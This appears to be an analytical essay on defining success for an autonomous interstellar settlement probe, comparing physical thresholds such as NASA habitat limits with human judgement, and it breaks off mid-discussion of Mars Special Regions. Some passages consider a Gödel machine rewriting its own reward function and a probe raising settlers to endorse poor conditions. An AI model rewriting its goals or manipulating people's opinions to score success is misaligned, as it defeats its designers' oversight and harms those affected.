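# Defining a successful settlement for an autonomous probe: physical thresholds or human judgement

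## Why a settlement probe needs its definition of success before launch

An autonomous settlement probe is a proposed spacecraft that would fly to another star without a crew and found a human settlement there. It would survey the star's planets, build somewhere for people to live and, in some versions, raise the first inhabitants from frozen embryos or genetic data. The proposals come from a small field of interstellar mission studies, which deals mostly with propulsion, mass, power and computing.

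An autonomous settlement probe has to decide at some point whether it has done its job. It will be too far away for people on Earth to decide for it, so its designers have to define a successful settlement before launch. They could use physical measurements and require a certain air pressure, a temperature range, a maximum radiation level and a minimum number of people alive. Or they could rely on human judgement and count the settlement as a success if humans would find it livable or if its inhabitants would endorse it. The same settlement can succeed under one definition and fail under the other.

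### What a Founder probe would do

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) sorts intelligent probes into four types. An Explorer carries out a science mission that its designers specified in advance, in a star system whose main features they already know. A Philosopher devises its own research programme in unfamiliar surroundings, forming and testing hypotheses. An Ambassador handles first contact with an extraterrestrial intelligence. A Founder, the type relevant to settlement, uses local materials on a large scale to set up a habitat ready for humans, and might even terraform, altering a whole planet's conditions to suit people. It needs all the Philosopher's abilities, and must also find and process resources and design, build and test things.

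*Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) describes the order of events. The probe launches, cruises, brakes and moves close to the star. The AI can run at full capacity only there, where sunlight can power its computers. It makes its first observations, works out a strategy, replicates enough machinery to build large structures, and then manufactures space colonies or further spacecraft. The sequence ends there, with no step for judging whether the colonies are any good.

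The settlers could follow on a world ship, a vast crewed vessel, but Hein and Baxter expect the cost to be extreme. As cheaper options, they suggest that a probe could carry the genetic material or print DNA on site from data that Earth transmits at the speed of light. Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012), in *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*, argued for frozen embryos because they can tolerate a slow journey. A mission to ensure humanity's survival can travel slowly, whereas people commonly expect a scientific mission to finish within a scientist's career, which requires a very fast ship. The scheme needs an artificial womb that can carry an embryo to birth, which did not exist when Edwards (2021), in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*, reviewed the prospects.

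Raising the first generation would be harder than bringing it to birth. The AI would have to do it with no adult human present, and Hein and Baxter are not sure that anyone understands childhood well enough to hand it to machines. They also ask whether it would be right for the probe to imprint the infants with chosen values, such as religious or libertarian ones, as it presumably could. Ordinary parents and teachers pass on values too, as they point out, and a probe that imposed very little might leave the children to be shaped by the odd circumstances of their upbringing. Either way, a Founder that raises its own settlers helps form the people whose opinion of the settlement its designers might want to consult.

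### Twenty-four years for an answer

Tau Ceti, a sunlike star that often appears in mission proposals, is 3.65 parsecs (about 11.9 light-years) away, according to *A comprehensive study on radial velocity signals using ESPRESSO* (Figueira, Faria and colleagues, 2025). No signal travels faster than light, so a probe there would wait nearly 24 years for Earth to answer a question, and just as long for the answer to a follow-up.

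Present-day spacecraft rely heavily on help from mission control. Hein and Baxter note that when something unexpected happens, a probe can put itself into a safe mode and wait for orders. But in a passage quoted in Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?*, the space engineer Alex Ellery writes that interstellar distances "preclude any human intervention from Earth", because sending diagnostic data one way and a software fix the other would take years.

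This is slightly too strong, because messages do reach the probe, only late. Hein and Baxter themselves consider transmitting an updated AI to a probe that has already arrived. A probe with only machines to look after could also wait. Özkural (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Brain Simulation Probes for Interstellar Expeditions*, estimates that the trip to Tau Ceti would take 132.2 years with a fusion engine, so a pause of twenty-four years on arrival would lengthen the mission by less than a fifth.

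Once there were people, the probe could not wait for Earth to decide. A leaking habitat or a sick child needs a decision that day, and the question of whether to keep having children at all comes up every year. Even before the first birth, anyone answering from Earth would be judging from a description twelve years old. There might also be no one left to answer, since on Özkural's figures the designers would be long dead. Earth could send revised instructions during the flight, and probably should, but the probe still needs a definition on board that works if no message ever comes.

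### What a success condition is

Space engineers already set success criteria, which "define what the mission must accomplish to be successful" (NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook*, system-design chapter). They develop these criteria by asking the mission's stakeholders what they need and want. According to the chapter, agreeing on objectives can be long and arduous, so engineers should keep going back to the stakeholders throughout the project. For a Founder probe, that option is mostly unavailable after launch.

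Call the test in the probe's goal that determines whether a settlement counts as achieved its *success condition*. In the simplest case it is a function $S$ that takes a description $x$ of the outcome and returns $S(x)=1$ for success and $S(x)=0$ for anything else. Özkural gives a navigational example in logical notation:

$$\text{DistanceLessThan}(\text{CurrentPos},\ \text{TauCeti},\ 1\text{-AU})$$

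An AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the condition holds when the probe is closer than that to Tau Ceti. Instruments can measure whether it does, and a system that learns from reward can receive a 1 if the condition holds and a 0 if it doesn't. It is much harder to write an equivalent condition for "people have a home here".

Choosing a target does not settle what counts as a successful settlement. Özkural picked Tau Ceti largely because it is close, and compared candidate planets by their Earth Similarity Index, a score for how much a planet resembles Earth. But Özkural listed the star's planets as unconfirmed, and Figueira and colleagues found that data from ESPRESSO, an instrument that looks for the slight wobble a planet causes in its star, give no conclusive evidence on their own for any planets there. The survey *SPORES-HWO. II. Companion Mass Limits and Updated Planet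 Properties* (2024) also found no planetary signal in 924 observations of Tau Ceti, though the reported planets are small enough to be at or below its detection limit. A probe might therefore arrive and find nothing to land on, and it would still need a definition of success to judge whether whatever it could build instead was good enough.

A building plan is different from a success condition. Hein and Baxter imagine a design program that surveys local resources, receives a requirement such as an air-tight volume, proposes an aluminium hull, and tests the idea by simulation or with small prototypes. Somebody has to supply the requirement. A probe could meet every requirement of this sort, one structure after another, without establishing that people can live in the settlement as a whole, which only the success condition addresses.

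The success condition also depends on what the mission is for. *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros, 2016) proposes the Genesis project, in which a small robotic craft would synthesise microbes on board and seed them on planets that stay habitable for too short a time to evolve complex life on their own. The project is explicitly not for human benefit, so a Genesis probe could succeed completely on a planet where humans could not survive. A Founder's mission is for people, so its success condition has to account for them.

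A definition of success can be wrong in two ways. It can lead to *false acceptance*, where the probe counts an outcome as a success that the designers would have rejected, or to *false rejection*, where it counts an outcome as a failure that they would have welcomed. On a mission carrying embryos, a false acceptance could start the births in a place that harms the children, and a false rejection could leave the embryos frozen permanently.

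Writing the success condition down before launch achieves little if the probe can rewrite it afterwards. *Space AI* (2025) envisages interstellar probes that "even reprogram themselves as needed". Hein and Baxter discuss a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may change any part of its own code, including the function that adds up its rewards, once it has proved that the change will earn it more reward. They leave open how anyone could be sure that such a machine would stay safe. The discussion below assumes that the success condition stays as the designers wrote it. This is a large assumption, but without it the choice of condition would matter little.

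### What the mission studies leave open

Hein and Baxter come closest to putting a Founder's goal into formal terms. They borrow a measure from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. For each goal $g$, a function $r_g$ takes a record of what the probe did and observed, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well it achieved the goal. The expected goal-achievement $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$ is then the total reward that an AI $\pi$ can expect for goal $g$ in environment $\mu$ over a period $T$. A Founder, they argue, must do at least as well on this measure as a Philosopher:

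$$V^{\pi_{\text{founder}}}_{\mu,g,T} \ \ge\ V^{\pi_{\text{philosopher}}}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Part of their reason is that for a Founder $r_g$ comes close to 1 "only if a number of strict safety conditions are satisfied".

Hein and Baxter list none of those conditions, and they didn't need to, since their aim was to estimate how capable the AI would have to be. A success condition would go in $r_g$, but the formula doesn't restrict what that condition can be. It could be a set of limits on air pressure or the opinions of the settlers. A page later, they say that the probe might build colonies in space or on a planet's surface, "depending on the judgment of the probe's AI", but again they do not say what the AI should weigh.

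An earlier essay, *Transcendence Going Interstellar* (Hein, 2014), makes a safeguard depend on the word "operational" without defining it. In one of its mission plans, a ship full of self-replicating machines goes ahead to build the colony. A second ship, carrying digital emulations of human minds, could then leave only if the colony is "operational". This sensibly avoids risking the passengers on a failed colony, but someone has to decide what "operational" means. At Tau Ceti's distance, Earth would also have to rely on the machines' own report, which would be nearly twelve years old when it arrived. Elsewhere in the essay, the emulated minds wake at the destination, assess the system and debate how to begin. That would allow something like human judgement at the destination, but the essay again gives no standard to judge by.

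Crowl, Hunt and Hein set the aim of their embryo mission as "a viable colony". "Viable" could mean that the colony's first children live to adulthood, or that it could last a thousand years without help, and a probe acting on that aim would need a definition that specifies which. Özkural offers rules for how specific a probe's goals should be, and gives the probe four main objectives: navigate, survey the planets, perform experiments and communicate. The probe could meet all four without establishing a settlement.

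Success could be defined in two ways. A *physical-threshold definition* uses only measurable quantities and the range permitted for each. A *human-referring definition* uses what some group of people finds, or would find, livable or acceptable.

Hardly anyone has written about the choice between physical thresholds and human judgement. Hein and Baxter complained in 2018 that publications on AI and interstellar travel described the AI itself only cursorily, and how it should recognise success is an even narrower question. The useful material comes from neighbouring fields. Researchers in habitability and planetary protection have experience with thresholds, and spacecraft engineers have experience with machines that must act on them. Philosophers of value have long argued about whose judgement should count and under what conditions. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue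 what their designers intend, have examined what happens when a capable system pursues a badly stated goal.

### Four test cases

Four imagined outcomes illustrate the comparison. In each, the probe has reached its destination, done its work, and must decide whether the result is a success.

On the *toxic-dust planet*, every quantity on the designers' list, including air pressure, temperature and radiation, is within its permitted range. But the dust contains a poison that the designers didn't think to list.

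The *thin-air planet* misses a single threshold, because its air pressure falls below the permitted minimum. People could live well there all the same.

The *orbiting habitat* is a large space station that the probe has built. It circles the star rather than a planet, and the people aboard have a good home.

In the *contented colony*, the probe has raised settlers from embryos, in poor conditions, to be satisfied with what they have. If asked whether the settlement is a success, they will sincerely say yes.

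## Success defined by physical thresholds

The plainest success condition is a list of things to measure, with a permitted range for each. Write $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the quantities and $[a_i,b_i]$ for the range permitted for the $i$th. Then

$$S(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i\le q_i(x)\le b_i\big]$$

where each bracketed term equals 1 if the quantity lies within its range and 0 if it doesn't. Because the terms multiply, a single failure brings the whole product to 0, and nothing else can compensate: perfect air doesn't make up for a temperature one degree too high. Some ranges have only one end. Population has a minimum, for instance, and radiation a maximum.

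Designers would also have to specify where each quantity must stay within its range, and for how long. Temperature varies across a planet, and a valley that meets the threshold in spring may fail in winter. If the designers leave these details open, the probe will have to define part of its own success condition.

### Limits for a human crew

Engineers already write lists of this kind for astronauts. NASA (2026) sets the conditions inside crewed spacecraft and habitats in the second volume of NASA-STD-3001, its human-spaceflight standard. In the first volume, NASA sets limits on radiation. These are the entries that matter most for a settlement:

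| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Total air pressure | above 34.5 kPa, up to 103 kPa |
| Inspired oxygen partial pressure | 145–155 mmHg as the target; down to 127 mmHg with health monitoring |
| Carbon dioxide partial pressure | at most 3 mmHg, averaged over an hour |
| Gas other than oxygen | at least 30% of the air |
| Temperature | 18–27 °C |
| Relative humidity | 25–75% |
| Cosmic-ray dose on a planet's surface | below 0.9 millisieverts (mSv) a day |
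| Radiation dose over a career in space | below 600 mSv |

Inspired oxygen partial pressure is the part of the air pressure that oxygen contributes once the airways have moistened the air. NASA calculates it as

$$P_{I}O_2=(P_B-47)\times F_{I}O_2$$

where $P_B$ is the total pressure in millimetres of mercury and $F_{I}O_2$ is the fraction of the air that is oxygen. At sea level this gives $(760-47)\times 0.21\approx 150$. The 47 is the pressure of water vapour at 37 °C, human body temperature. It is also the pressure below which body fluids start to vaporise, which NASA's *Habitable Atmosphere* (2023), a technical brief, treats as the point that a cabin must stay above. An animal with a cooler body would need a different constant.

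The entries depend on one another, so a list that limited total pressure but not oxygen would allow an atmosphere that hardly anyone could live in. The pressure floor of 34.5 kPa is the lowest pressure at which a cabin can hold a normal amount of oxygen and still have 30% of some other gas, which protects the crew's lungs and reduces the risk of fire. Ordinary air at that pressure, with 21% oxygen, would deliver only about 44 mmHg of oxygen, roughly a third of the permitted minimum.

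NASA wrote these limits for crews, and a probe that applied them to settlements would have to reject places where people already live. More than 20 million people live in Mexico City, at about 2,240 metres, where the same formula gives roughly 112 mmHg of inspired oxygen, below the 127 mmHg floor. NASA is cautious because nobody knows how little oxygen people can tolerate during spaceflight. It tells designers to stay near sea-level values unless they have a strong case for something else.

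Stephen Dole of the RAND Corporation drew up an early list of requirements for whole planets in *Habitable Planets for Man* (1964). Dole wanted worlds where large numbers of people could live comfortably and enjoyably without much protection from their surroundings. The requirements included a mean annual temperature between 0 and 30 °C over at least a tenth of the surface, gravity no more than 1.5 times Earth's, and inspired oxygen between 60 and 400 mmHg. Dole's oxygen minimum corresponds to an altitude of about 6,400 metres on Earth, higher than any permanent town. It is less than half of NASA's minimum, which is too high for Mexico City to meet.

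The radiation limits fit a settlement even less well. In a habitat that just met the daily limit of 0.9 mSv, a settler would reach the career limit of 600 mSv after 667 days, and a child born there would exceed it before the age of two. The two limits don't conflict for NASA because its astronauts go home. If designers instead spread 600 mSv over a seventy-year life, they would get about 8.6 mSv a year. That is nearly three times the background radiation that the average American receives, which *Out of This World*, an article from the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, gives as 3 mSv a year.

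NASA chose the 600 mSv limit to keep the average added risk of dying from cancer below 3%, using a model of a 35-year-old woman, rather than to mark the dose at which the body fails. It chose 3% because that is comparable to the risk from smoking or lack of exercise. MSK reports that the Canadian, Russian and European agencies allow 1,000 mSv, though their astronauts have the same biology. According to SpaceNews, NASA's earlier limits ranged from 180 mSv for a 30-year-old woman to 700 mSv for a 60-year-old man. Those limits also used a 3% risk, but NASA required 95% confidence that the true risk was no higher, whereas it now requires only that the mean estimate be below 3%. A dosimeter can show whether a settler has received 600 mSv, but not how much cancer risk is acceptable or how sure the designers should be of staying below it.

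Another gap is that NASA's limits on radio-frequency exposure assume everyone exposed is an adult. NASA took the limits from an engineering standard for the general population and relaxed them by removing a safety margin meant for children, because there are no children in the astronaut corps. A Founder that raised its first settlers from embryos would have to restore that margin and check every other threshold for the same assumption.

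### How many settlers are enough

A list for a settlement also needs a minimum population, and the published estimates run from about a hundred people to about forty thousand.

In *Computing the Minimal Crew for a Multi-generational Space Travel Towards Proxima Centauri b*, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi (2018) simulated a ship's population over a 6,300-year voyage. They found that 98 people at departure were enough for the crew to survive in every run. The population was reviewed every year, and strict rules limited births and controlled who could have children with whom. With only 25 couples and a complete ban on inbreeding, about half of the simulated crews died out.

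Cameron Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a Genetically Viable Population for Multigenerational Interstellar Voyaging*, estimated that a voyage of about 150 years, or five generations, would need 14,000 to 44,000 people for the travellers to arrive in good genetic health. Smith recommended 40,000, of whom 23,400 would be of reproductive age. Smith based the estimate on what biologists know about mutation, chance loss of gene variants and population crashes in humans and other vertebrates.

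*Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Jean-Marc Salotti, 2020) compares the hours of work that a Mars colony would need each year with the hours that its members could supply. It does not consider genetics. Larger groups do better because many jobs, such as maintaining an air system, take little more time for fifty people than for five. In Salotti's example, the minimum is 110 people.

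Smith recommended a population about 400 times as large as Marin and Beluffi's, for a voyage a fortieth as long. Better genetic data might narrow that gap but couldn't close it, because Marin and Beluffi wanted the smallest crew that could last under close control of reproduction, while Smith wanted a population with a comfortable genetic margin. Salotti's figure of 110 is close to Marin and Beluffi's 98 only by coincidence, since his concerns labour and theirs concerns inbreeding.

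A designer who wrote "at least 98 people" into the success condition would therefore be implicitly assuming that somebody will decide which settlers may have children together. The estimates also fit a Founder poorly, because stored embryos or genetic data could supply most of the variety that Smith wanted from living people, and the probe's machines could do much of the work that Salotti assigned to settlers. But 110 newborns would satisfy "at least 110 people" and could do none of the work on which that figure is based. The condition would have to specify ages, and probably how long the population must sustain itself.

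### Matching a habitat to an organism

In *A Terminology and Quantitative Framework for Assessing the Habitability of Solar System...*, astrobiologists Apai, Barnes and colleagues (2025) propose a more general way to set up the problem. Their Quantitative Habitability Framework replaces "is this place habitable?" with "how likely is it that this organism could live here?" They spent three years reviewing how scientists use the word "habitable" and concluded that no universal definition is available, because what is habitable depends on what life requires, and biologists have no agreed definition of life.

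The calculation compares two models. The habitat model, $H$, describes the place. A scientist combines general knowledge about planets with whatever measurements exist for this one, and gets a probability for each possible state $x$ of the environment, where a state is a set of values such as a particular temperature together with a particular pressure. The viability function, $V$, describes the organism: $V(x)$ is the probability that it is viable in state $x$. The suitability of the habitat, $Q$, is the viability in each state weighted by how probable that state is, added up over all the states:

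$$Q=\int V(x)\,H(x)\,dx$$

In practice, a computer draws many possible versions of the planet from $H$, applies $V$ to each, and calculates the share in which the organism could live.

A threshold list is a special case in which $V$ equals 1 inside the permitted ranges and 0 everywhere else. So is the test that astronomers use most often, whether a planet could have liquid water on its surface. Apai and colleagues write it as

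$$V_{\text{water}}(T,P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 273\text{ K}<T<373\text{ K and } P>0.006\text{ bar}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Although this formula doesn't mention any organism, astronomers look for water rather than liquid methane because life on Earth needs it. The test is also a poor guide to whether a planet suits a particular organism. Apai and colleagues modelled a planet resembling TRAPPIST-1e, a rocky planet of a small, cool star, and found its surface compatible with liquid water. Its suitability was 69% for methane-producing microbes but only 13% for cyanobacteria, the microbes that release oxygen by photosynthesis, because cyanobacteria can't tolerate temperatures above about 343 K (70 °C) and the modelled surface was probably hotter than that. For a cooler planet modelled on the neighbouring TRAPPIST-1f, the figures were 93% and about 80%.

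Every list of thresholds for a settlement is some organism's viability function, whether or not its designers think of it that way. NASA's list is for a healthy adult astronaut on a mission. Planetary-protection rules for Mars use a similar list for microbes from Earth. "Physical" therefore describes how designers state the test, in units an instrument can read, while the numbers come from people's bodies and sometimes their preferences. For its temperature range, for example, NASA started from ASHRAE 55, a standard for the conditions in which most people in a building feel comfortable.

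Nobody has yet written the viability function that a Founder would need. Apai and colleagues give examples for microbes and discuss plants and fungi, but leave out mammals and birds, which regulate their own body temperature. They expect a viability model to cover what an organism needs "to complete its life cycle and sustain a stable population". For humans, that means pregnancy, childhood and old age, over several generations. NASA's limits come largely from data on adults who spent months away from Earth. A designer would have to guess most of $V$ for humans living in partial gravity or under a steady dose of cosmic rays.

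The paper stresses that $Q$ is always an inference from the two models, never an absolute result. The current software also assumes constant conditions, although a user could repeat the assessment for a series of dates. A settlement would need repeated assessments because a habitat that suits people in its first year may no longer suit them in its fiftieth.

### From forecasts to a decision

The framework helps with a problem that a bare list ignores, which is that the probe will often have to act on forecasts. Suppose that the permitted temperature is 18 to 27 °C, and that the probe expects a habitat to settle at 25 °C, with a standard deviation of 3 °C and a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of error. The suitability is the probability that the temperature falls inside the range:

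$$Q=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{27-25}{3}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{18-25}{3}\right)\approx 0.748-0.010\approx 0.74$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability of a value below a given point. The central forecast is well inside the range, but the habitat still has about a one in four chance of failing, nearly always by being too hot.

Now suppose the probe is almost sure of the temperature, and the list has six independent conditions, each with a 0.95 chance of holding. The chance that all six hold is $0.95^6\approx 0.74$, so a habitat with one doubtful condition can get the same score as a habitat with six good ones. With twenty such conditions, the score would fall to 0.36. Designers who add conditions to make the list safer also make it harder for any real place to pass, unless the probe can measure and control each quantity more precisely.

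Independence is a strong assumption here. A slow leak lowers both total pressure and oxygen, so those two conditions would tend to fail together. The chance of passing all six conditions would be 0.70 if no two ever failed together and 0.95 if all six always did. The probe would need to model how the quantities are connected as well as forecast each one.

Designers would also have to choose how high $Q$ must be before the probe goes ahead. If they wanted 0.95 overall from six independent conditions, each would have to hold with a probability of about 0.991. They cannot establish by measurement that 0.95 is the right figure, because it depends on how many failed settlements they would risk for a successful one, and on whether the probe could pause and improve the habitat before starting any births.

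Even the 0.74 in the temperature example is ambiguous. It could mean a 26% chance that the habitat will be permanently outside the range. But if the 3 °C spread describes daily and seasonal variation, it could mean that the habitat is certain to be outside the range 26% of the time, mostly on hot afternoons. Settlers could cope with hot afternoons far more easily than permanent heat. The list has to specify which case it rules out, which is why NASA attaches an averaging time to its carbon dioxide limit.

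Apai and colleagues point out a deeper limitation of multiplying criteria. If one factor in a product of probabilities is low, the product must be low too, so astronomers can discard a planet on a single bad result. But several high factors don't guarantee that a planet is suitable unless the list is complete. If the six conditions above had left out a seventh with only a 0.1 chance of holding, the true suitability would be about 0.07. An incomplete list of real needs can give good grounds for rejecting a place but only very weak grounds for accepting one, as with the toxic-dust planet. This is a problem for a success condition, whose purpose is to accept a place.

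### The case for a list

The best argument for thresholds is that people can check them while there is still time to change them. The comparison with Mexico City took one line of arithmetic and exposed a serious fault in a list that specialists had written carefully. Designers could also test a draft against every inhabited place on Earth and thousands of simulated planets, give it to hostile critics, and search it for contradictions, such as a minimum pressure that is incompatible with the required mix of gases. A condition such as "people would be content there" would be much harder to test, since critics would first have to agree on how the probe would interpret it.

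The probe could also check the conditions with existing equipment. In its revised standard, NASA suggests sampling air pressure every second, oxygen and carbon dioxide every five seconds, and temperature, humidity and dust every minute. Several sensors can measure the same thing, and if they disagree, at least one is faulty. People on Earth could repeat the test with the recorded readings, which would reach them nearly twelve years later, and check whether the probe had applied its condition correctly.

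A third advantage is that opinions at the destination cannot change the result. If carbon dioxide in the contented colony is at 10 mmHg, the settlement fails, however happy its inhabitants say they are. A probe that shapes the settlers' attitudes as it raises them cannot improve its score by doing so. This protects the settlers, but only from poor conditions that appear on the list.

Physical thresholds still involve judgement, because people choose the numbers. NASA chose a 3% risk of fatal cancer, and other agencies chose differently. But those choices were open to challenge. NASA asked the US National Academies to review its radiation proposal before adopting it, and critics could object to the result in public. Fixing the numbers before launch at least means that the people responsible are alive to debate them.

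A probe's instruments cannot check every threshold that designers might want to set. For example, NASA wants its procedures to keep the risk of decompression sickness, which people can get when the pressure around them falls, below 4% with 95% confidence. By conventional statistics, showing this takes 74 test exposures with no cases. A probe with no people aboard cannot run such a trial, so it would depend on results from Earth. There may be no results for conditions that nobody has lived in, such as a lifetime in a third of Earth's gravity.

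### What stays off the list

A pass-or-fail list treats everything inside its ranges as equally good, so a career dose of 590 mSv counts the same as one of 50 mSv. NASA, however, holds that no added dose is safe, and requires programmes to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable even when it is well below the limit. What is reasonably achievable depends on the cost of extra shielding and the crew's other needs, so designers couldn't turn it into a fixed range. A probe with only the list would have no reason to add shielding once the dose fell under 600 mSv.

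A crew's food needs go beyond physical quantities. NASA sets an average energy supply of 3,035 kilocalories per person per day, which would fit easily into a list of thresholds. But it also requires food that the crew finds acceptable, because people who dislike their food eat too little of it. Food must score at least 6 on a nine-point scale of liking. Since those scores have to come from people, a strictly physical definition of success would include the calorie requirement but leave out the acceptability requirement.

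Much of what makes a life worth choosing has no obvious unit. A well-run prison can keep its air, temperature and food within every range in NASA's table. Designers could add measurable substitutes, such as floor space per person, hours of daylight or the number of other children within walking distance, and some would probably help. But they would still have to decide how much floor space is enough, and the only sensible way to do that is to ask what people need it for. The omissions in NASA's standard matter less for astronauts, who volunteer after hearing what the mission involves and expect to return. Settlers whom a probe raises from embryos would not have agreed to the mission and would have nowhere else to go.

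## How fixed thresholds fare in unforeseen environments

The argument against relying on a fixed list is that people choose thresholds from environments they know, and the destination may differ from all of those in some quantity that nobody thought to list. The probe will find or build whatever passes the test, so a place could pass without being livable. A livable place could also fail, because the permitted ranges come from familiar places too. Each step of this argument has a decent objection, and a couple of the objections narrow the conclusion considerably.

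### The same bodies on a different planet

A limit that the designers set correctly is still correct at Tau Ceti, 11.9 light-years away, because physics and human physiology don't change with distance. Body fluids start to vaporise at 47 mmHg there, as on Earth, and breathing too much carbon dioxide still causes headaches.

That is a good reply to the worry that thresholds set on Earth will be wrong elsewhere, but it doesn't help with quantities for which no threshold was set. Designers know what to limit mainly from what has already hurt people, which can't include a hazard that is absent from Earth or always too weak here to matter.

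Even when specialists foresee a hazard, they may not set a threshold for it. *Findings of the Mars Special Regions Science Analysis Group* (Beaty, Buxbaum and colleagues, 2006) tabulates more than twenty factors that might affect whether microbes from Earth could survive and reproduce on Mars, including ultraviolet light, low pressure, dust composition, strongly oxidising soils and toxic metals such as arsenic and cadmium. The group set thresholds only for temperature and the availability of water.

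The group had a sound reason for leaving out toxins. Cold and dryness are the main obstacles to life on Mars, and the group wanted to identify places where microbes might grow, so that engineers could clean any spacecraft going there. Ignoring toxins makes Mars look more hospitable to microbes than it is, but the worst result is a spacecraft cleaner than it needed to be. A settlement probe that ignored toxins would also overrate the planet, but it would then start raising children there, and the toxins could harm them.

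The toxic-dust planet is an example of this. Let $p$ be the concentration of the poison. Since $p$ does not appear in the success condition $S$, the probe gets $S=1$ whether $p$ is zero or lethal. If $p$ is lethal, the result is a false acceptance even when every instrument works perfectly.

### Searching for whatever passes

If a hazard that nobody listed is rare, a probe is unlikely to meet it, as long as the hazard is unrelated to the quantities on the list. Designers could then treat it as one more small risk on a very risky mission.

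Suppose, though, that a planet is mostly too cold, and the probe surveys 1,000 valleys for one that is warm enough. It finds 20. Five are warm because they are sheltered and sunny, and 15 because of volcanic heat. Twelve of the volcanic valleys also vent a poisonous gas that isn't on the list, and no other valley does. So 60% of the valleys that pass are poisonous, compared with 1.2% of all the valleys. This happens because most of the warm valleys on that planet are volcanic, even though the probe hasn't exploited the wording of its goal or tampered with its sensors.

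The risk of an unlisted hazard at a place that meets the thresholds depends on why places pass. If many pass for ordinary reasons, the hazard is about as rare among them as it is elsewhere. If hardly any pass, those that do probably have something unusual about them, which the designers should identify before they trust the result.

A probe that builds its habitat has a similar problem with materials. If two sealants both hold the required air pressure, but one slowly gives off a toxic vapour that no threshold covers, the probe will choose whichever is easier to make.

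Building also changes the site. Beaty and colleagues warned that a spacecraft can create conditions in which microbes could reproduce, even where the ground was too cold or dry before it arrived. Whether this happens depends on the spacecraft's design, destination and activities, so they recommended judging each case separately. A settlement with a power plant and a few hundred people would alter its surroundings much more than a lander does, and continuous monitoring would detect changes only in the listed quantities.

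### Safety margins and longer lists

Engineers usually deal with uncertainty by adding a margin. If the permitted range for a quantity is $[a_i,b_i]$, they can require it to stay within $[a_i+m_i,\ b_i-m_i]$. This guards against a badly calibrated sensor, a poor forecast or a limit that is slightly wrong, but not against a hazard that no threshold covers. On the toxic-dust planet, doubling every margin would not help the probe detect the poison, and would make it more likely to reject good places.

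A longer list of thresholds does better, because one that included the thousands of poisons chemists know would catch arsenic in the dust. But each extra condition gives a sound habitat another chance to fail, as the six-condition example showed. The list would also still miss any poison that chemists hadn't discovered.

Designers could avoid that last problem by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The probe would accept only air made up of named gases in named proportions, and only dust made up entirely of approved minerals. This would save the settlers on the toxic-dust planet, provided that the probe's instruments could detect the poison. But almost any natural planet will have something in its soil that is not on the list, most of it probably harmless, so the probe might never accept an open settlement.

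Another option is to set a fixed threshold on a measurement that responds to many hazards at once. For example, the designers could require that 95% of a colony of mice survive for a year on local air, water and food. The mice would react to a fast-acting poison even if nobody had listed it. They would be much less useful for detecting a poison that took thirty years to cause harm or that affected only people.

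The approved list is more promising in a sealed habitat, where the probe can make air from known gases, build with known materials and keep the planet's dust outside. The argument from unforeseen environments applies most strongly to settlers living in the open on a planet. It weakens as the habitat more closely copies conditions in which people have already lived, and is weakest for a closed habitat whose contents the designers specified before launch.

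### Livable places that fail

The thin-air planet fails because of a single number. Suppose that its air pressure is 33 kPa, or about 247.5 mmHg, and that 70% of the air is oxygen. NASA's formula for inspired oxygen then gives

$$(247.5-47)\times 0.70\approx 140\text{ mmHg}$$

The planet's oxygen pressure is above NASA's minimum of 127 mmHg and well above the 112 mmHg that people breathe in Mexico City. The other 30% of the air satisfies NASA's rule about gases other than oxygen. The planet fails only NASA's minimum of 34.5 kPa for total pressure. That limit exists mostly to guarantee enough oxygen and other gases, which the planet already has.

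Multiplying pass-or-fail scores also gives 33 kPa the same 0 as a vacuum. The designers could replace the cutoff with a graded viability function of the kind that Apai and colleagues describe, so that 33 kPa scored almost as well as 35. The thin-air planet would then no longer fail, which is a strong reason not to use hard limits where nothing in the body changes abruptly. A graded function would still miss the toxic dust, because it has no variable for the poison.

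Dole's temperature requirement applied to a share of a planet's surface, which an orbiting habitat doesn't have. The probe could count this as a failure, or find that the quantity has no value and $S$ can't be calculated. Dole also set a maximum for gravity. If "gravity" means the pull of the habitat's own mass, a habitat where everybody floats would pass. If the designers then added a minimum, a habitat that spun to give people their normal weight would fail.

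Careful designers could prevent this by defining gravity as the force that a person feels when standing on the floor, and by applying the temperature limits to the places where people live. Hein and Baxter already expect that a probe might build colonies in space, so designers have reason to plan for them. But someone has to notice before launch that the thresholds implicitly refer to a planet. Missing this would be a serious mistake, because physical thresholds are most trustworthy for settlements like sealed stations.

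False rejection is fairly safe if the probe can move on to another site or keep improving the one it has. If it has no better site and no way to raise the pressure, a limit that is 1.5 kPa too strict leaves the embryos frozen permanently. To decide how strict the limit should be, designers therefore need to know how many other chances the probe will have, which they can't learn from human physiology.

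### Mars Special Regions

Planetary scientists have already tried to define a biological phrase in numbers, and have spent two decades maintaining the definition. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty obliges states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, has a voluntary policy that helps them comply. Part of it covers places on Mars where microbes from a spacecraft might multiply and spoil the search for Martian life.

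In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor photographed gullies that suggested liquid water might have flowed on the surface recently, and that some parts of Mars were therefore more suitable for life than others. In response, COSPAR created the category of *Special Region* after a workshop in April 2002. According to the National Academies' *Planetary Protection and Mars Special Regions*, the definition covered any region "within which terrestrial organisms are likely to propagate", or one with a high potential for existing Martian life. It gave examples, such as places with liquid water, but set no numerical limits.

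NASA adopted the concept of Special Regions in 2005 and asked the US National Research Council to review its rules for protecting Mars. The council's committee concluded that there wasn't enough data to tell Special Regions from the rest of the planet, and advised NASA to treat every landing as a landing in a Special Region until there was. This cautious approach would have been expensive, because every lander would have needed the stringent cleaning that NASA gave the Viking landers in the 1970s. NASA then asked a group of specialists for a "quantitative clarification" of the definition.

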